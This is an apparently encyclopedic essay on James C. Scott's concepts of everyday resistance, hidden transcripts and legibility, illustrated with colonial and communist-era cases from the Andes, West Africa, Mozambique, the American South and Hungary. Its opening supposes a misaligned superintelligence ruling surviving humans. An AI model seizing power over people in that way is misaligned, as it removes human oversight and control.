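# Everyday resistance and illegibility under colonial rule compared with surveillance by a superintelligence

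## What are everyday resistance, hidden transcripts and legibility?

Everyday resistance consists of the quiet, disguised and undeclared acts by which people reduce what a stronger party can take from them. The American political scientist James C. Scott introduced the term in the 1980s to describe the actions of people such as peasants who hid part of a harvest, slaves who worked slowly and conscripts who deserted. Many people under colonial rule lived in a similar way. They obeyed in public but kept a good part of their labour, crops, movement and opinions from their rulers, often in places where the rulers could not follow. If an artificial superintelligence came to rule the humans who survived its rise, would they keep any of that unseen autonomy?

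A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. An AI is misaligned when its goals are not those its makers or other humans would want it to have. Here, an overseer is a misaligned superintelligence that holds power over surviving humans. No such overseer exists, so claims about one rest on argument rather than on the fieldwork and archives used to study peasants and slaves. Scott's terms are useful in both cases because they distinguish what a ruler can see from what a ruler needs.

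### Everyday resistance

When Scott started teaching during the Vietnam War, he wanted to know how peasant revolutions happen, as he recalled in Vinthagen's *Interview with James C. Scott* (2020). He grew disillusioned as he saw how often a successful revolution produced a stronger state that governed the peasants more harshly than the old one had. Rebellions were also rare, and rulers crushed most of them. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he turned to what peasants did when they were not rebelling.

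The book is based on fieldwork in a rice-growing village of seventy households in Kedah, a state in the north-west of peninsular Malaysia. Scott lived in the village for fourteen months between 1978 and 1980 and gave it the pseudonym Sedaka. Farmers there had begun growing two rice crops a year in 1972, and the richer ones had profited. Combine harvesters arrived in 1976 and eliminated two-thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless labourers. Scott found a great deal of conflict over these changes, but very little of it was open.

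His 1989 essay, *Everyday Forms of Resistance*, defines resistance as any act by which a member of a lower class intends to reduce or refuse a claim that a higher class makes on that class, such as rent, tax or deference. Acts intended to advance the lower class's own claims, such as those to work, land or respect, also count. Because the definition depends on intention, the act does not have to be collective or successful. Gossip and withheld deference count, as does hiding grain, but a poor peasant's theft from another poor peasant does not.

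The intentions of people who resist in secret are hard to establish because they have every reason to hide them. A slave who takes a chicken may be angry at the master, hungry, or enjoying the risk. Scott therefore looks at the pattern instead of the single theft. He is willing to call a practice resistance if it is widespread, if the popular culture around it treats it as just, and if the ruler's power rules out most other ways of objecting. He also applies the term well beyond peasants. Landowners who bribe officials and split up their titles to escape a land reform are using the same methods against a state stronger than they are. On that wider reading, the concept would also cover humans under a superintelligent overseer, though the two would hardly be classes in one society.

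The techniques on Scott's list range from mild to deadly: foot-dragging, dissimulation, false compliance, feigned ignorance, desertion, pilfering, smuggling, poaching, slander, arson, sabotage, anonymous threats, and surreptitious assault and killing. Many have an open counterpart with the same aim. Squatters who move onto an estate a few at a time want the same land as a crowd that invades it, and deserters may want to end the same war as mutineers. But squatters make no public claim that the authorities have to answer, and they can leave when armed men arrive and come back later.

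Scott argues that everyday resistance is collective even when each squatter or pilferer acts alone and for his own benefit, because none of them would last long without other people's silence. A slave who steals grain depends on every other slave who knows about it to keep quiet. In eighteenth-century England, prosecutors alleged that a blacksmith had broken down a dam built to make a fish pond, but they could not find one witness within five miles to testify against him. Scott mentions the case in a chapter of his 1990 book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, which a blog reposted as Claustrophobia Collective's *The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups* (2009). In *Resistance without Protest and without Organization* (1987), he notes that peasants in disguise sacked a tithe collector's granary in Haute-Savoie in 1736, and that the authorities found nobody to give evidence. No one had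 to organise this silence, because people knew what their neighbours thought of informers and had to go on living among them.

Small acts of resistance can also add up. Scott cites the historian Armstead Robinson's estimate that as many as 250,000 men deserted the Confederate army or avoided conscription during the American Civil War, while slaves behind the lines reduced the army's food supply by shirking and fleeing. Such acts don't always succeed. When Soviet cultivators hid or destroyed their produce in 1929 and 1930, Stalin responded with full collectivisation. By the estimate Scott uses, the deportations, executions and famine that followed killed at least ten million people. According to Scott, some historians, including Eric Hobsbawm and Eugene Genovese, doubt that such acts amount to more than coping.

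Nearly all of Scott's examples involve disguise, which takes two main forms. In the first, the message is clear but the messenger is hidden. English farm labourers in the Captain Swing disturbances of the 1830s came at night, disguised and carrying torches, and insisted on the destruction of threshing machines. The farmer knew what they wanted and what class of people they were, but not which men, so he lacked attribution, the means of tying an act to the person who did it. In the second, the speaker is known but the message is ambiguous. Slaves sang spirituals about deliverance in the Old Testament, and Malay villagers told stories about a mouse-deer who outwits stronger opponents. Arsonists in early eighteenth-century France threatened rich farmers by promising that a red cock would wake them. The farmers understood the threat, but its wording left the speaker a way to back out.

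Each form of disguise relies on a different gap in the ruler's knowledge. Better identification would expose the men with torches, but it would not help the master against the spirituals, because he already knew who was singing. To punish the singers for sedition, he would have to establish what they meant or be willing to punish them without knowing.

### The Malaysian rice tithe

Scott described in particular detail how villagers in Sedaka evaded the *zakat*, an Islamic tithe of one-tenth of the gross harvest. The case is postcolonial. Malaya had been independent since 1957, and when Scott studied the village in 1978–80, its people were dealing with a Malay-led government that held elections. Scott observed the evasion firsthand, so the case gives a close view of how quiet refusal works.

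Farmers paid the tithe in rice to fund charity and religious education. They gave it locally and voluntarily until 1960, when the provincial authorities took over its administration and required farmers to register their acreage and yields. Villagers complained that landlords who did not farm, businessmen, officials and growers of other crops all escaped the tithe, and that not one sack of grain had come back to the village for its poor. Most villagers still gave private tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours, religious teachers and harvest workers. Scott takes this as evidence that they minded the injustice of the official tithe more than the loss of the rice.

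Cultivators evaded the tithe in four ways. Some, especially smallholders and tenants, refused to register their land with the collector. Others registered but declared fewer acres or a smaller crop than they had. Some delivered less rice than they owed even on their false declaration. And the rice they delivered was of the worst quality, spoiled by damp, already sprouting, or mixed with straw and stones, so that a sack gave far less milled grain than its weight suggested. In a local sample that Scott thought probably representative, the state received on average less than a fifth of the legal tenth, or under 2 per cent of the harvest.

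There were no riots, petitions or demonstrations. The tithe officially remained in force, but the villagers made it meaningless in practice. An outsider would have had to compare actual yields with receipts to notice. The villagers had good reason to avoid open protest, since very effective repression and police work had followed the rare public demonstrations by Malay peasants.

Concealment was only part of the reason the farmers could evade the tithe. According to Scott, the authorities could have collected more by prosecuting thousands of people, raising the penalties and hiring more staff, though this might have cost more than it brought in. He argues that they held back because the ruling party was competing for the Muslim vote and did not want to alienate its rural supporters. The tithe collector was also the party's local strongman. In two decades the religious courts had charged only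 two villagers with failing to pay, and both belonged to the opposition. The farmers had leverage, which is the power subordinates have when the ruler needs something they can withhold, in this case votes.

The importance of the votes is less certain than the 1989 essay suggests. Talking to Vinthagen in 2017, Scott called Malaysia's elections of that time fake and said nobody imagined that the ruling party could be replaced. But a party sure of winning may still want contented supporters, and leniency lost the government little revenue. As Scott pointed out in 1987, it relied mainly on trade, corporate and excise taxes and had never drawn much from food farming. The disguise also made the evasion easy to overlook. Each year that the government overlooked it made a later crackdown harder, because farmers came to regard their evasions as customary.

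### Public and hidden transcripts

While living in Sedaka, Scott kept his opinions to himself to stay neutral, and he wrote that he had developed a "hidden transcript" of his own. He built the phrase into a theory in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*. The public transcript is what subordinates and rulers say and do in each other's presence, and the hidden transcript is what subordinates say and do among themselves, out of the rulers' hearing. The book covers slaves, serfs, untouchables and others in many periods, and takes much of its material from histories written by other people. Understanding Society's *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) calls it less empirical than the village study.

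In *Weapons of the Weak*, Scott reports a rent dispute from the village that illustrates both transcripts. Rosni, a widow, rented a little under three acres from Abu Saman, a shop owner with more than seventeen acres of rice land. He came to ask for a higher rent, two seasons in advance, pleading poverty because his wife was ill and he had hospital bills and debts. Rosni did not believe him, but she did not say so and answered with her own troubles, a bad crop and a pregnant daughter who could not work. Before leaving, he mentioned that someone else had asked about the land. Within a week she sent him the higher rent, but for only one season, and he kept the money and said nothing more. Their politeness was part of the public transcript, while Rosni's disbelief, which she voiced only after he had gone, was part of the hidden one.

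Scott found the same split when he asked about incomes. When a poor man stated his earnings, richer neighbours who were listening immediately said he had earned more. Nobody objected when a rich man stated his, but over the next few days poorer villagers would tell Scott privately that the figure was too low.

The gap between the public and hidden transcripts widens with the danger. "The more menacing the power, the thicker the mask," Scott writes in a passage that Cochrane quotes in *The Arts of Resistance*. Scott also writes that the hidden transcript is least inhibited when two conditions are met. People must be in a secluded place that the ruler's control and surveillance can hardly reach, and everyone present must be a close confidant who shares the experience of domination. Either condition can fail without the other. An informer may be present even when the master is miles away, and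 the master may overhear a conversation among close friends.

The sociologist Barrington Moore thought that fantasies of revenge could help preserve domination by using up energy in harmless words. Scott disagreed. He cited experiments suggesting that people who have been thwarted unjustly stay about as angry as before unless they can injure the person responsible, though he conceded that the findings were not conclusive. He also pointed out that many revolts began during carnivals, which were supposed to release tension safely. His main argument, however, was that talk and practice sustained each other. English cottagers who told one another that the forest was theirs by custom also took wood and game from it, and their talk made it shameful to inform on a poacher. He therefore regarded the hidden transcript as a condition of practical resistance, not a substitute for it. As American Anthropologist's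 *From the Archives* observes, the hidden transcript also counts against the theory of false consciousness. That theory holds that subordinates come to accept their rulers' account of the world, but people who mock that account in private have not accepted it.

Historians have the least evidence where people hid their opinions best. Scott could listen to people in Sedaka, but he had almost no record of what the English poachers said to each other. He inferred it from the poaching itself, a threatening letter to a gamekeeper, and two deer-stealers who declared, shortly before they were hanged, that the poor might lawfully take deer.

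### Legibility

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott examined the same relation from the ruler's side. He began by trying to explain why states so often seem to be the enemy of people who move around, such as nomads, runaway slaves and the hill farmers of Southeast Asia. He came to see the many attempts to settle them as part of a larger effort to make society legible. Legibility is the degree to which a ruler can identify, count, locate and understand people and what they produce. Illegibility is the lack of it, whether deliberate or not.

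Scott calls premodern states "partially blind" because they knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land, harvests and whereabouts, or even who they were. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban proposed an annual census to Louis XIV, telling him he would enjoy being able to review the condition of his whole realm in an hour from his own office.

Land surveys were one way officials closed the gap. Rights to land followed local customs, which could be extremely complicated. Neighbours understood these customs but a tax official from the capital did not, though no one had designed them to keep him out. A cadastral map, which shows who holds each piece of taxable land, gave him a record he could use without knowing the village. The state also gave the map's categories the force of law, so whoever the map listed as the holder became the holder in fact, whatever the custom had been. Permanent surnames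 worked similarly for people, replacing local naming habits with names a clerk could enter in a central register.

Rulers make things legible by leaving out detail. Early modern treasuries reduced a forest almost entirely to one number, the revenue from the timber that could be cut in a year. That number left out the leaves that villagers used for fodder, the bark they used for medicine, and the hunting, grazing and charcoal-making in the forest. Scott compares such records to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official. Omissions like these can matter a great deal. Written rules, for example, don't include everything workers know, so workers who follow them to the letter can bring production almost to a halt.

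Legibility can benefit the people a state records as well as the state itself. The same registers that helped with taxes and conscription also made public-health measures and poor relief possible. Scott compares legibility to beekeeping. To get honey from an old straw hive, the keeper usually had to drive off the bees and often destroyed the colony. The removable frames of a modern hive let the keeper inspect the colony, judge how much honey it has made, and take some while leaving the bees enough for the winter.

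The Malaysian rule that farmers must register their acreage was a small legibility project, and the farmers who refused to register resisted it by withholding the information it required. Hungarian peasants did something similar on a national scale after the Second World War, when the communist government forced them to deliver crops. Whenever land came under a new jurisdiction, for example through inheritance or transfer to a cooperative, a fraction of it disappeared from the records. By 1954, according to the estimate that Scott cites, 1.3 million acres of arable land had gone missing. The government had sent more than a fifth of the peasants to prisons or internment camps by 1953, but it depended on local officials for its figures, and a smaller recorded acreage made it easier for those officials to meet their own targets. In China, in the years after the famine of the Great Leap Forward,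 team leaders on the collective farms underreported their harvests to their superiors for much the same reason. Despite their extensive paperwork, these modern states still got their information about the countryside from people who had an interest in leaving the numbers wrong.

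## How did colonial subjects stay out of their rulers' sight?

Colonial governments relied on such informants even more heavily, because few of their own officials lived in the countryside or spoke its languages. Their subjects took advantage of this. Some left the village where the government had listed them, and some left the colony. Others stayed and spoiled the work, or met after dark.

### Leaving the register in the Andes

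In the 1570s Francisco de Toledo, the Spanish viceroy of Peru, organised a labour draft, the *mita*, for the silver mines at Potosí in present-day Bolivia. Each year it could take one-seventh of the adult men in sixteen highland provinces, but it applied only to *originarios*, who lived in the villages the authorities had assigned them to. A man who moved elsewhere became a *forastero*, an outsider, and escaped the draft. The *yanaconas*, who worked for Spaniards, towns or the Church, were also exempt, as were the people of fourteen other highland provinces.

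Many men avoided forced labor in the mines of Potosí by moving away. In 1633 the government had ordered about 4,500 men a week to Potosí, but later in the century the mines received 2,000 or fewer, according to Cole's *Viceregal Persistence versus Indian Mobility* (1984). For about half of these, the *kurakas*, the Indigenous nobles who governed the villages, sent silver instead of men. The silver was meant for hiring substitutes, but the mine owners usually kept it.

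The government in Lima did not know where the missing men were. The mine owners said they had run away to the exempt provinces. Ranchers, kurakas and local officials, who wanted the same workers for themselves, blamed the mines for depopulating the villages. Both sides called for a census, each in the provinces that would prove its case. The viceroys put it off for thirty years, partly because a low count might have forced them to reduce the draft. They also had nobody they trusted to do the counting. The kurakas and the *corregidores*, the Spanish district officials, knew the people, but they wanted low quotas for their districts and workers for their own businesses. Professional census takers cost too much.

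The Duke of La Palata, who arrived as viceroy in 1681, ordered a count of all eighty-three Peruvian districts. It was to begin everywhere on 1 October 1683, so that nobody could avoid it by moving. Each corregidor had to fill eight books with the age, sex and kin group of every Indigenous person, sorted under headings such as present, absent and outsider.

As soon as people heard about La Palata's census, they set out for places where the labour draft had never applied, hoping that officials would count them there and leave them alone afterwards. Some gave false names and birthplaces. The instructions reached the highlands only days or weeks before the count began, many corregidores could not understand them, and the count took five years. La Palata had set rewards for finding unrecorded people and penalties for missing any, so officials also listed passing travellers and people they knew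 only from a baptismal record. The same man could appear as a yanacona in one place, an outsider in two more and an originario in a fourth, sometimes under different names.

Even so, the count produced some rough findings. The region's Indigenous population had fallen by nearly half since 1573. Outsiders and yanaconas made up about half of those left in the sixteen draft provinces, and outsiders made up nearly three-quarters of the population in some of the exempt ones. Most of the exempt provinces had not grown, however, so the many runaways the mine owners had described were not there, or at least not on the lists. Many of the missing had presumably died, and many others were living openly in someone else's village, where the draft did not apply to them. In *Migración y tributación en los Andes*, Gil Montero (2013) compares two southern districts in the same census and treats the draft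 as one of the main causes of flight.

La Palata also did not realize that the outsiders were already contributing to village quotas. Each village owed its quota as a community, and its kuraka raised the money by renting land to outsiders, collecting from women and old men, and selling coca. Officials in Lima had never needed to know who paid what. In 1688 and 1689, La Palata made the outsiders individually liable for the draft and for the same tribute as everyone else. His new rules outlawed the kurakas' methods and relied on lists that included many people who had since died or moved away.

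Outsiders and originarios fled together, this time mostly to the lowlands and other areas beyond Spanish control. At least twice, prisoners being taken to Potosí killed or wounded their guards and escaped. In 1692 the next viceroy exempted the outsiders again and cut the labor draft to 1,367 men a week.

### Crossing a frontier

The Andean migrations fit what the historian Michael Adas calls avoidance protest in *From Avoidance to Confrontation* (1981). The term covers flight, sectarian withdrawal and other ways of expressing discontent that minimise clashes with the oppressor. Adas suggests that people in most preindustrial societies may have preferred avoidance to confrontation, and he criticises historians for neglecting it.

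Adas himself studied Southeast Asia. From 1830, the Dutch government made villages on Java grow export crops, and in the 1840s peasants fled from forced tobacco growing. Dutch officials and the Javanese regents under them earned a commission on the crops villages delivered, so they had little reason to report hardship, and the government could easily remain unaware of it until people had left.

People fleeing the authorities in French West Africa often crossed a colonial border. The French demanded taxes, forced labour, supplies and, during the First World War, soldiers. They also undermined the chiefs, and a special penal code for Africans, the *indigénat*, let administrators punish people without a trial. In *Migrations as Revolt*, Asiwaju (1976) studied people who responded by leaving Ivory Coast and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), many of them for the British colony of the Gold Coast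 (now Ghana). The British did not conscript soldiers there, were slow to introduce a head tax, and had stopped using forced labour regularly by 1927. Asiwaju concludes that migration harmed Africans far less than armed revolt did but had much the same effect on the French authorities.

In 1917 many of the Sanwi people of south-eastern Ivory Coast crossed into the Aowin district of the Gold Coast. Closely related Akan-speaking peoples lived on both sides of the border, and British officials discussed how hard it was to identify the refugees. The Idoo, in the west of Ivory Coast, had no such refuge. The nearest foreign state was Liberia, whose government treated its rural subjects much as the French did, and in May 1919 several groups fled from Liberia into Ivory Coast.

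The French saw much of this exodus. They sent inspectors to investigate it in 1935 and 1936, and one listed the population loss by district. But even when an administrator knew how many people had left, he could not reach them once they had crossed the border. The figures also do not show why people left. Cocoa farms in the Gold Coast were hiring people from the same French territories, and a man who hated the head tax might also have wanted the wages, so Asiwaju seems optimistic in thinking it is easy to tell protest migrants from those looking for work.

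### Cotton that would not grow

In colonial Mozambique, the Portuguese government granted territories to private companies, and smallholders in those territories had to grow cotton and sell it for cash. *Cultivating change*, a study of the system's long-term effects, dates it from 1926 to 1961 and notes that women bore most of the burden. The historian Allen Isaacman's *Cotton Is the Mother of Poverty* (1996) is the main account of the system's later and harsher decades. According to a summary of the book, officials forced nearly a million peasants to grow cotton and told them where to live, how to organise their work and whom to trade with.

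In an earlier article with the same main title, published in 1980, Isaacman and his co-authors described how growers got around these orders. Some cooked the seed before planting it so it could not sprout, and told the overseer that the soil was unsuitable. Others planted late, cleared less land than required, or spent their time on food crops. Some smuggled cotton over the border to get a better price, and others fled.

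Cotton also fails for ordinary reasons, so an official who saw a bare field could not easily tell whether the soil was poor or the growers had cooked the seed. Only the growers knew, and they appeared to comply, like the Malaysian farmers who handed over wet rice for the tithe. The Portuguese also wrongly assumed, when they set cotton policy, that the countryside had plenty of idle labour. Isaacman's book refutes this, according to a review by Hirtz (1997). Growing enough food already took up most of people's time.

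There is no count of how many growers cooked their seed or how much cotton the companies lost. Across the regime as a whole, a few growers prospered, but most earned next to nothing and went hungry because they had less time for food crops. Whatever they managed to keep back did not free most of them from growing cotton or from poverty.

### Worship at night

Enslaved people in the southern United States hid their religious meetings. They were not strictly colonial subjects, because the country had been independent since the 1770s, but slavery there had begun under colonial rule, and owners controlled the people they enslaved more closely than most colonial governments could control their subjects. Albert Raboteau's *Slave Religion* (1978) is the standard history of their worship.

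Many owners allowed or required slaves to attend services under white supervision, where preachers told them to obey their masters and not to steal. After Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher, led a revolt in Virginia in 1831, the state banned black people from preaching. Patrols broke up night meetings and whipped the people they caught.

Slaves held their own services anyway, in cabins, gullies and woodland clearings that they called hush harbours. Peter Randolph, who had been enslaved in Virginia, recalled that the first to arrive in the woods broke boughs from the trees to point the way for the others. Some groups hung up wet quilts to deaden the sound. Many former slaves remembered turning an iron pot upside down by the door to catch the noise. A pot is unlikely to have muffled a whole congregation, and some historians suspect it also had a religious meaning.

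The owners knew that such meetings took place, since they sent out patrols, but they usually didn't know when or where the meetings were held or who was there. They also could not hear the prayers for freedom, which slaves had good reason to leave out of the supervised services. Nobody knows how many meetings took place or what share of slaves attended.

### Why did rulers know so little?

Colonial subjects could stay out of sight partly because there were few officials to watch them. The historian Anthony Kirk-Greene, in *The Thin White Line* (1980), counted slightly more than 1,200 British administrators in all of Britain's African colonies in the late 1930s. They governed about 43 million people, roughly 36,000 each. A district officer often stayed for only a few years, seldom knew all the languages of his district well, and heard much of what people told him through an interpreter. He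 could not check the tax roll himself, so he relied on the village headman, who might leave out his relatives or anyone who had bribed him.

Sara Berry connects this shortage to money in *Hegemony on a Shoestring* (1992). London expected its African colonies to pay for themselves, so officials tried to govern cheaply through chiefs and what they took to be traditional custom. When they asked chiefs and elders what custom said about, for example, who had the right to a piece of land, they received conflicting answers, because the people they asked were often parties to the dispute. The argument continued after an official ruling, which gave people a new reason to dispute their ancestry and history, since these now affected who got the land. In Berry's account, officials lacked a way to choose between rival versions of custom more than they lacked information.

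In India the British had more sources of information. C. A. Bayly's *Empire and Information* (1996) describes the newswriters, runners and spies who informed Indian rulers before the British conquest. The East India Company hired many of them, and they helped it win its wars. But Bayly thinks the British had too little of what he calls affective knowledge, which people gain by marrying into a community or sharing its beliefs. In the early nineteenth century British officials came to live further apart from Indians and relied more on surveys, statistics and formal reports. They learned a lot about land and revenue this way, but much less about what people were saying to each other.

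Bayly links this gap to what he calls information panics. In the 1830s, officials became convinced that a vast secret brotherhood of stranglers, the Thugs, was murdering travellers all over India. There were real murders, but the officials' belief in a single conspiracy owed much to their own fears and to the testimony of captured men trying to save their lives. In 1857, a real rebellion took the British largely by surprise. British ignorance could therefore harm innocent people as well as protect those with something to hide.

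Officials also asked questions that did not fit the way people lived. Spanish law assumed that Indigenous people belonged to one place and stayed there. In Quito, people had moved around since before the conquest, so Spanish records classed many of them as outsiders or vagabonds, with no community to collect their tribute or send them to the labour draft. *Useful vagabonds* describes how the administration had to invent a new tax category for them in the seventeenth century. These people had not moved around to deceive the Spanish, whereas La Palata's outsiders partly had, but a clerk in Lima would have had trouble telling the two groups apart.

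### Measuring legibility

Rulers sometimes had little reason to learn more. *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* (Garfias and Sellars, 2021) explains this with a model in which a local intermediary collects taxes for a distant ruler. Revenue is high only if the year is good and the intermediary works hard. When revenue is low, the ruler cannot tell whether the harvest was bad or the intermediary was lazy, much as the Portuguese could not tell poor soil from cooked seed. The ruler also receives a signal about whether the year was good, and the model defines legibility as the probability, *q*, that this signal is right. At 0.5 the signal is no better than a coin toss, and at 1 it is always right.

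When *q* is low, threatening collectors with dismissal does little good, because the ruler would often sack a hard-working one after a drought. It is cheaper to leave collectors alone and reward good results generously, which is indirect rule. When *q* is high, the threat works and the ruler can pay collectors less, though taking direct control has its own cost. Under indirect rule, a slightly better signal brings the ruler no immediate benefit, because no collector will lose his post over it. A sensible ruler may therefore stay ignorant for a long time.

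Garfias and Sellars test the argument on colonial Mexico. In the early decades the Crown left much of the country to *encomenderos*, settlers who collected tribute and labour from Indigenous communities and kept order in return. It gradually replaced them with *corregidores*, whom it could hire and fire. In the 1550s miners began refining silver with mercury, which they used in a known proportion to the silver they produced. Mexico had no large source of mercury, and the Crown monopolized its sale. By tracking its mercury sales, the Crown could now estimate a district's silver output without asking anyone there.

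The study found that after the 1550s, the share of encomiendas that had passed to direct rule rose by about 15 percentage points more in mining districts than in other districts. The effect was larger where the Crown had known less beforehand, and smaller where the danger of rebellion was greater.

Because silver's value alone might have drawn the Crown to these districts, Garfias and Sellars also looked at cochineal, a valuable red dye whose output remained hard to observe. When cochineal became more profitable, the Crown did not tighten its control over the districts that produced it. This supports their explanation, although they describe the evidence as indirect. The early advantage also lasted. Over the next two centuries the Crown placed new treasuries closer to the mining districts, and in a summary of the published version Garfias and Sellars (2024) report that these areas also received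 more post offices. The study measures how the Crown governed, not how much silver or tribute people hid from it.

*Jurisdictional Havens* (Guardado and Franco-Vivanco, 2025) finds that Indigenous communities in Mexico lasted better where a royal official and a religious mission were both within one or two days' walk. It divides the country into squares about eleven kilometres across. Squares that were this close to both have more speakers of Indigenous languages today, and more communal land, than comparable squares nearby. Squares more than two days' walk from a royal official or a mission have fewer speakers, although one might expect remoteness to have protected them. The paper proposes that officials and missionaries competed for the same people, who could use one against the other. Communities in the overlapping areas brought more lawsuits over land and taxes in the eighteenth century,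 and officials privately rated such districts as less profitable posts. Keeping a language is not the same as evading a tax, but these communities seem to have kept some autonomy even though two authorities could see them.

Other researchers have tried to measure how well states know their people from mistakes in censuses. People who do not know their exact age tend to give a round number, so a census may record far more people aged 40 than 39 or 41. In a real population the numbers change smoothly from one age to the next, so the size of these spikes shows how many people are guessing. Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, use this age-heaping to measure what they call state presence, the extent to which contact with the state affects people's decisions. Their data cover more than 75 countries between 1950 and 2012. They reason that people learn their exact age when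 the state requires it for school, voting or military service, and when it gives them documents and teaches them to count.

Lee and Zhang give the example of Soviet Central Asia in the 1920s. The new government set a minimum age for marriage and required couples to register with proof of their ages, but many men went on marrying and reporting births through a mullah instead. Across the countries they study, Lee and Zhang find that weaker state presence goes with a higher risk of civil war, even after accounting for economic conditions.

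Age-heaping is an imperfect measure of what a ruler can see. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari note that economic historians usually read it as a sign of poor numeracy, while scholars in other fields attribute it to culture or to the state. Lee and Zhang also distinguish the state's presence from obedience to it. For example, they think Italians evade the state's rules with great ingenuity despite dealing with it constantly.

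Better information tends to bring in more tax. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023), in *No taxation without informational foundation*, find this across countries and in the histories of Argentina and Chile. But the gain may depend on stable government. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the land register that France began under Napoleon, argues that such a register may raise revenue only locally in unstable times.

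### Who wrote the records?

Open rebels, as Scott points out, tend to leave manifestos, membership lists and police reports, but people who hide grain or cook seed so that it won't grow try to leave no evidence. Historians can therefore document mostly the evasion that someone noticed. If a village deceived its collector every year and he never found out, the archive contains only his accounts, which show nothing wrong.

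Most of the surviving documents also come from officials. Asiwaju's account of the West African migrations relies heavily on letters and reports by French administrators, who had to explain to their superiors why people were leaving. Material that governments published could be even less reliable. *Labour market in colonial Africa* finds that official documents from the late 1920s and the Paris colonial exhibition of 1931 bore no relation to how workers from Upper Volta actually lived. It reconstructs their recruitment from internal inspection reports and letters instead. For the Andes, *Caciques Tribute and Migration in the Southern Andes* prefers lawsuits to the reports of corregidores and inspectors. The parties to a lawsuit also distorted the facts, but in different directions, so a historian can compare their accounts.

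Interviews can recover part of what officials missed. Isaacman conducted more than 160 interviews in Mozambique and used them alongside the archives of the state and the cotton companies. Hirtz admires the resulting book but complains that it treats the colonial state as a single force that hardly changed over the decades. Much of the evidence for secret worship comes from more than 2,300 accounts that a government project collected from former slaves in the 1930s. Most of the interviewers were white, and an elderly black person in the segregated South might still be careful about what to tell them. Many of the people interviewed had also been children when slavery ended some seventy years earlier.

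Official records can exaggerate evasion as well as miss it. The mine owners of Potosí wanted more workers, so they had reason to claim that the missing men were in hiding, though many were probably dead. A district officer who had failed to meet his cotton or tax quota could blame the villagers' cunning, and his superiors in the capital had few ways to check.

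## Did everyday resistance work because it was unseen?

Historians have to judge what everyday resistance achieved from these uneven records. Scott's largest claims are that it helped defeat the Confederacy, forced communist Hungary to relax its hold on the villages, and brought about China's farm reforms. Specialists agree that very many people took part in each case but are less sure how much effect it had. The authorities also knew a good deal about much of this resistance.

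### Desertion from the Confederate army

The Confederacy was the breakaway government of the slaveholding Southern states, which fought the United States from 1861 to 1865. Scott's account of its collapse follows the historian Armstead Robinson's *Bitter Fruits of Bondage*, which gives more weight to class conflict among Southerners than to the North's larger armies and industry. Poor white farmers from the hill country resented laws that let many planters' sons stay home, and they deserted in great numbers. Scott says their absence was decisive in General Robert E. Lee's defeat at Antietam in September 1862.

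*Desertion, Cowardice and Punishment*, by Weitz, gives the official count of deserters as slightly over 103,000. This doesn't conflict with Robinson's 250,000, which also included draft avoiders, but the records behind any such total are poor. For North Carolina, the official number is 23,000, but one historian who worked through the service records arrived at about 14,000, according to NCpedia's *Civil War Desertion*. Some missing soldiers also weren't deserters. In August 1864, according to an article on HistoryNet, the 10th South Carolina Infantry had 529 men on its rolls and only 255 present. Most of the others were sick or prisoners of war, and the regiment listed just seven as absent without authority.

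About one Union soldier in ten also deserted, so the desertion rate alone cannot explain why the South lost. Weitz argues that the South suffered more from desertion because it had about half the North's population, and more than two-fifths of its people were slaves, whom it did not use as combat troops. It also had to send men to hunt the deserters. Lee's army was missing more than 7,000 men when it entered Maryland before Antietam, but some came back after the fighting, and the army recovered in time to win at Fredericksburg and Chancellorsville. *The Free State of Jones and the 'Poor Man's Fight'* (2016) dates the critical losses to the last months of 1864. By then Lee was under siege and Union armies held much of the South, so desertion at that stage was probably as much a result of defeat as a cause of it. As Aaron Sheehan-Dean notes, historians still disagree over whether social division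 or military defeat mattered more, though few would deny that both played a part.

The army knew about all of this, because officers called the roll and could name the missing men. Yet in the summer of 1862, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Military Executions during the Civil War*, courts-martial sentenced only 12 per cent of convicted deserters to death, and 40 per cent of those were pardoned. That left about 7 per cent of convicted deserters facing a firing squad. The public disliked seeing volunteers shot, and the army wanted its soldiers back, which is also why it seldom expelled deserters. The Union offered to send home any Confederate who crossed its lines and swore allegiance, and more than 30,000 had accepted by 1865.

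### Hungarian land and crops

In 1948 Hungary's communist government began pressing peasants into collective farms, while demanding ever larger deliveries from those who still farmed for themselves. Scott's account of their response relies on István Rév's *The Advantages of Being Atomized* (1987). Farmers hid sheep in wells, slaughtered pigs at night by the light of a floating wick, and kept chickens under the bed. Some forged birth certificates, because people over 65 qualified for a lower quota. Rév is also the source for the 1.3 million missing acres.

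Other historians describe a similar amount of land going out of use openly. The government moved many owners to distant plots to make room for the collectives, and they often took factory jobs instead of farming there. József Nagy's study of state control over arable farming, *A szántóföldi művelés állami irányítása és a paraszti gazdálkodás feltételei* (2001), reports that about 500,000 hectares (1.2 million acres) lay uncultivated by the spring of 1953. Horváth's *Communist Agricultural Policy and the First Wave of Collectivisation in Hungary* (2019) says that farmers also "donated" land to the state to escape the taxes on it, until the state stopped accepting it in 1952. Rév's and Nagy's totals are close enough that they may partly be counting the same fields, though this is only a guess. If they are, the government knew where much of the missing land was and still could not get a crop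 from it.

Rév's claim that more than a fifth of the village population was in prisons and camps is harder to accept, since that would have meant roughly a million people. Horváth mentions four thousand convictions for endangering the public supply, as well as tens of thousands of farmers convicted in show trials. Kovács and Kovács (2011), in *Collectivisation and Decollectivisation in Hungary*, write of many hundreds of thousands of criminal proceedings. These figures differ widely, but the repression was certainly heavy. According to Freedom First 1956's *The misery of the kulaks*, a page on a commemorative website, the prisons became so full that convicted peasants went on a waiting list.

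Having nothing to hide did not protect people from being listed as kulaks, the official label for rich peasants and class enemies. The authorities wanted to find one or two in every village. Kovács and Kovács report that 71,603 farms ended up on the kulak lists, including 22,000 whose owners had no land.

Hiding grain became much harder once the government made everyone thresh on a shared floor, but the government still struggled to get people to work well. Horváth reports that individual farmers, despite the taxes, usually got yields 10 to 20 per cent higher than the cooperatives. Vasary argues in *Agrarian Policies 1950s* that peasants also had some indirect influence over policy, because they could delay collective work and put their labour into something else. In 1953 a new prime minister, Imre Nagy, allowed people to leave the cooperatives, and many did.

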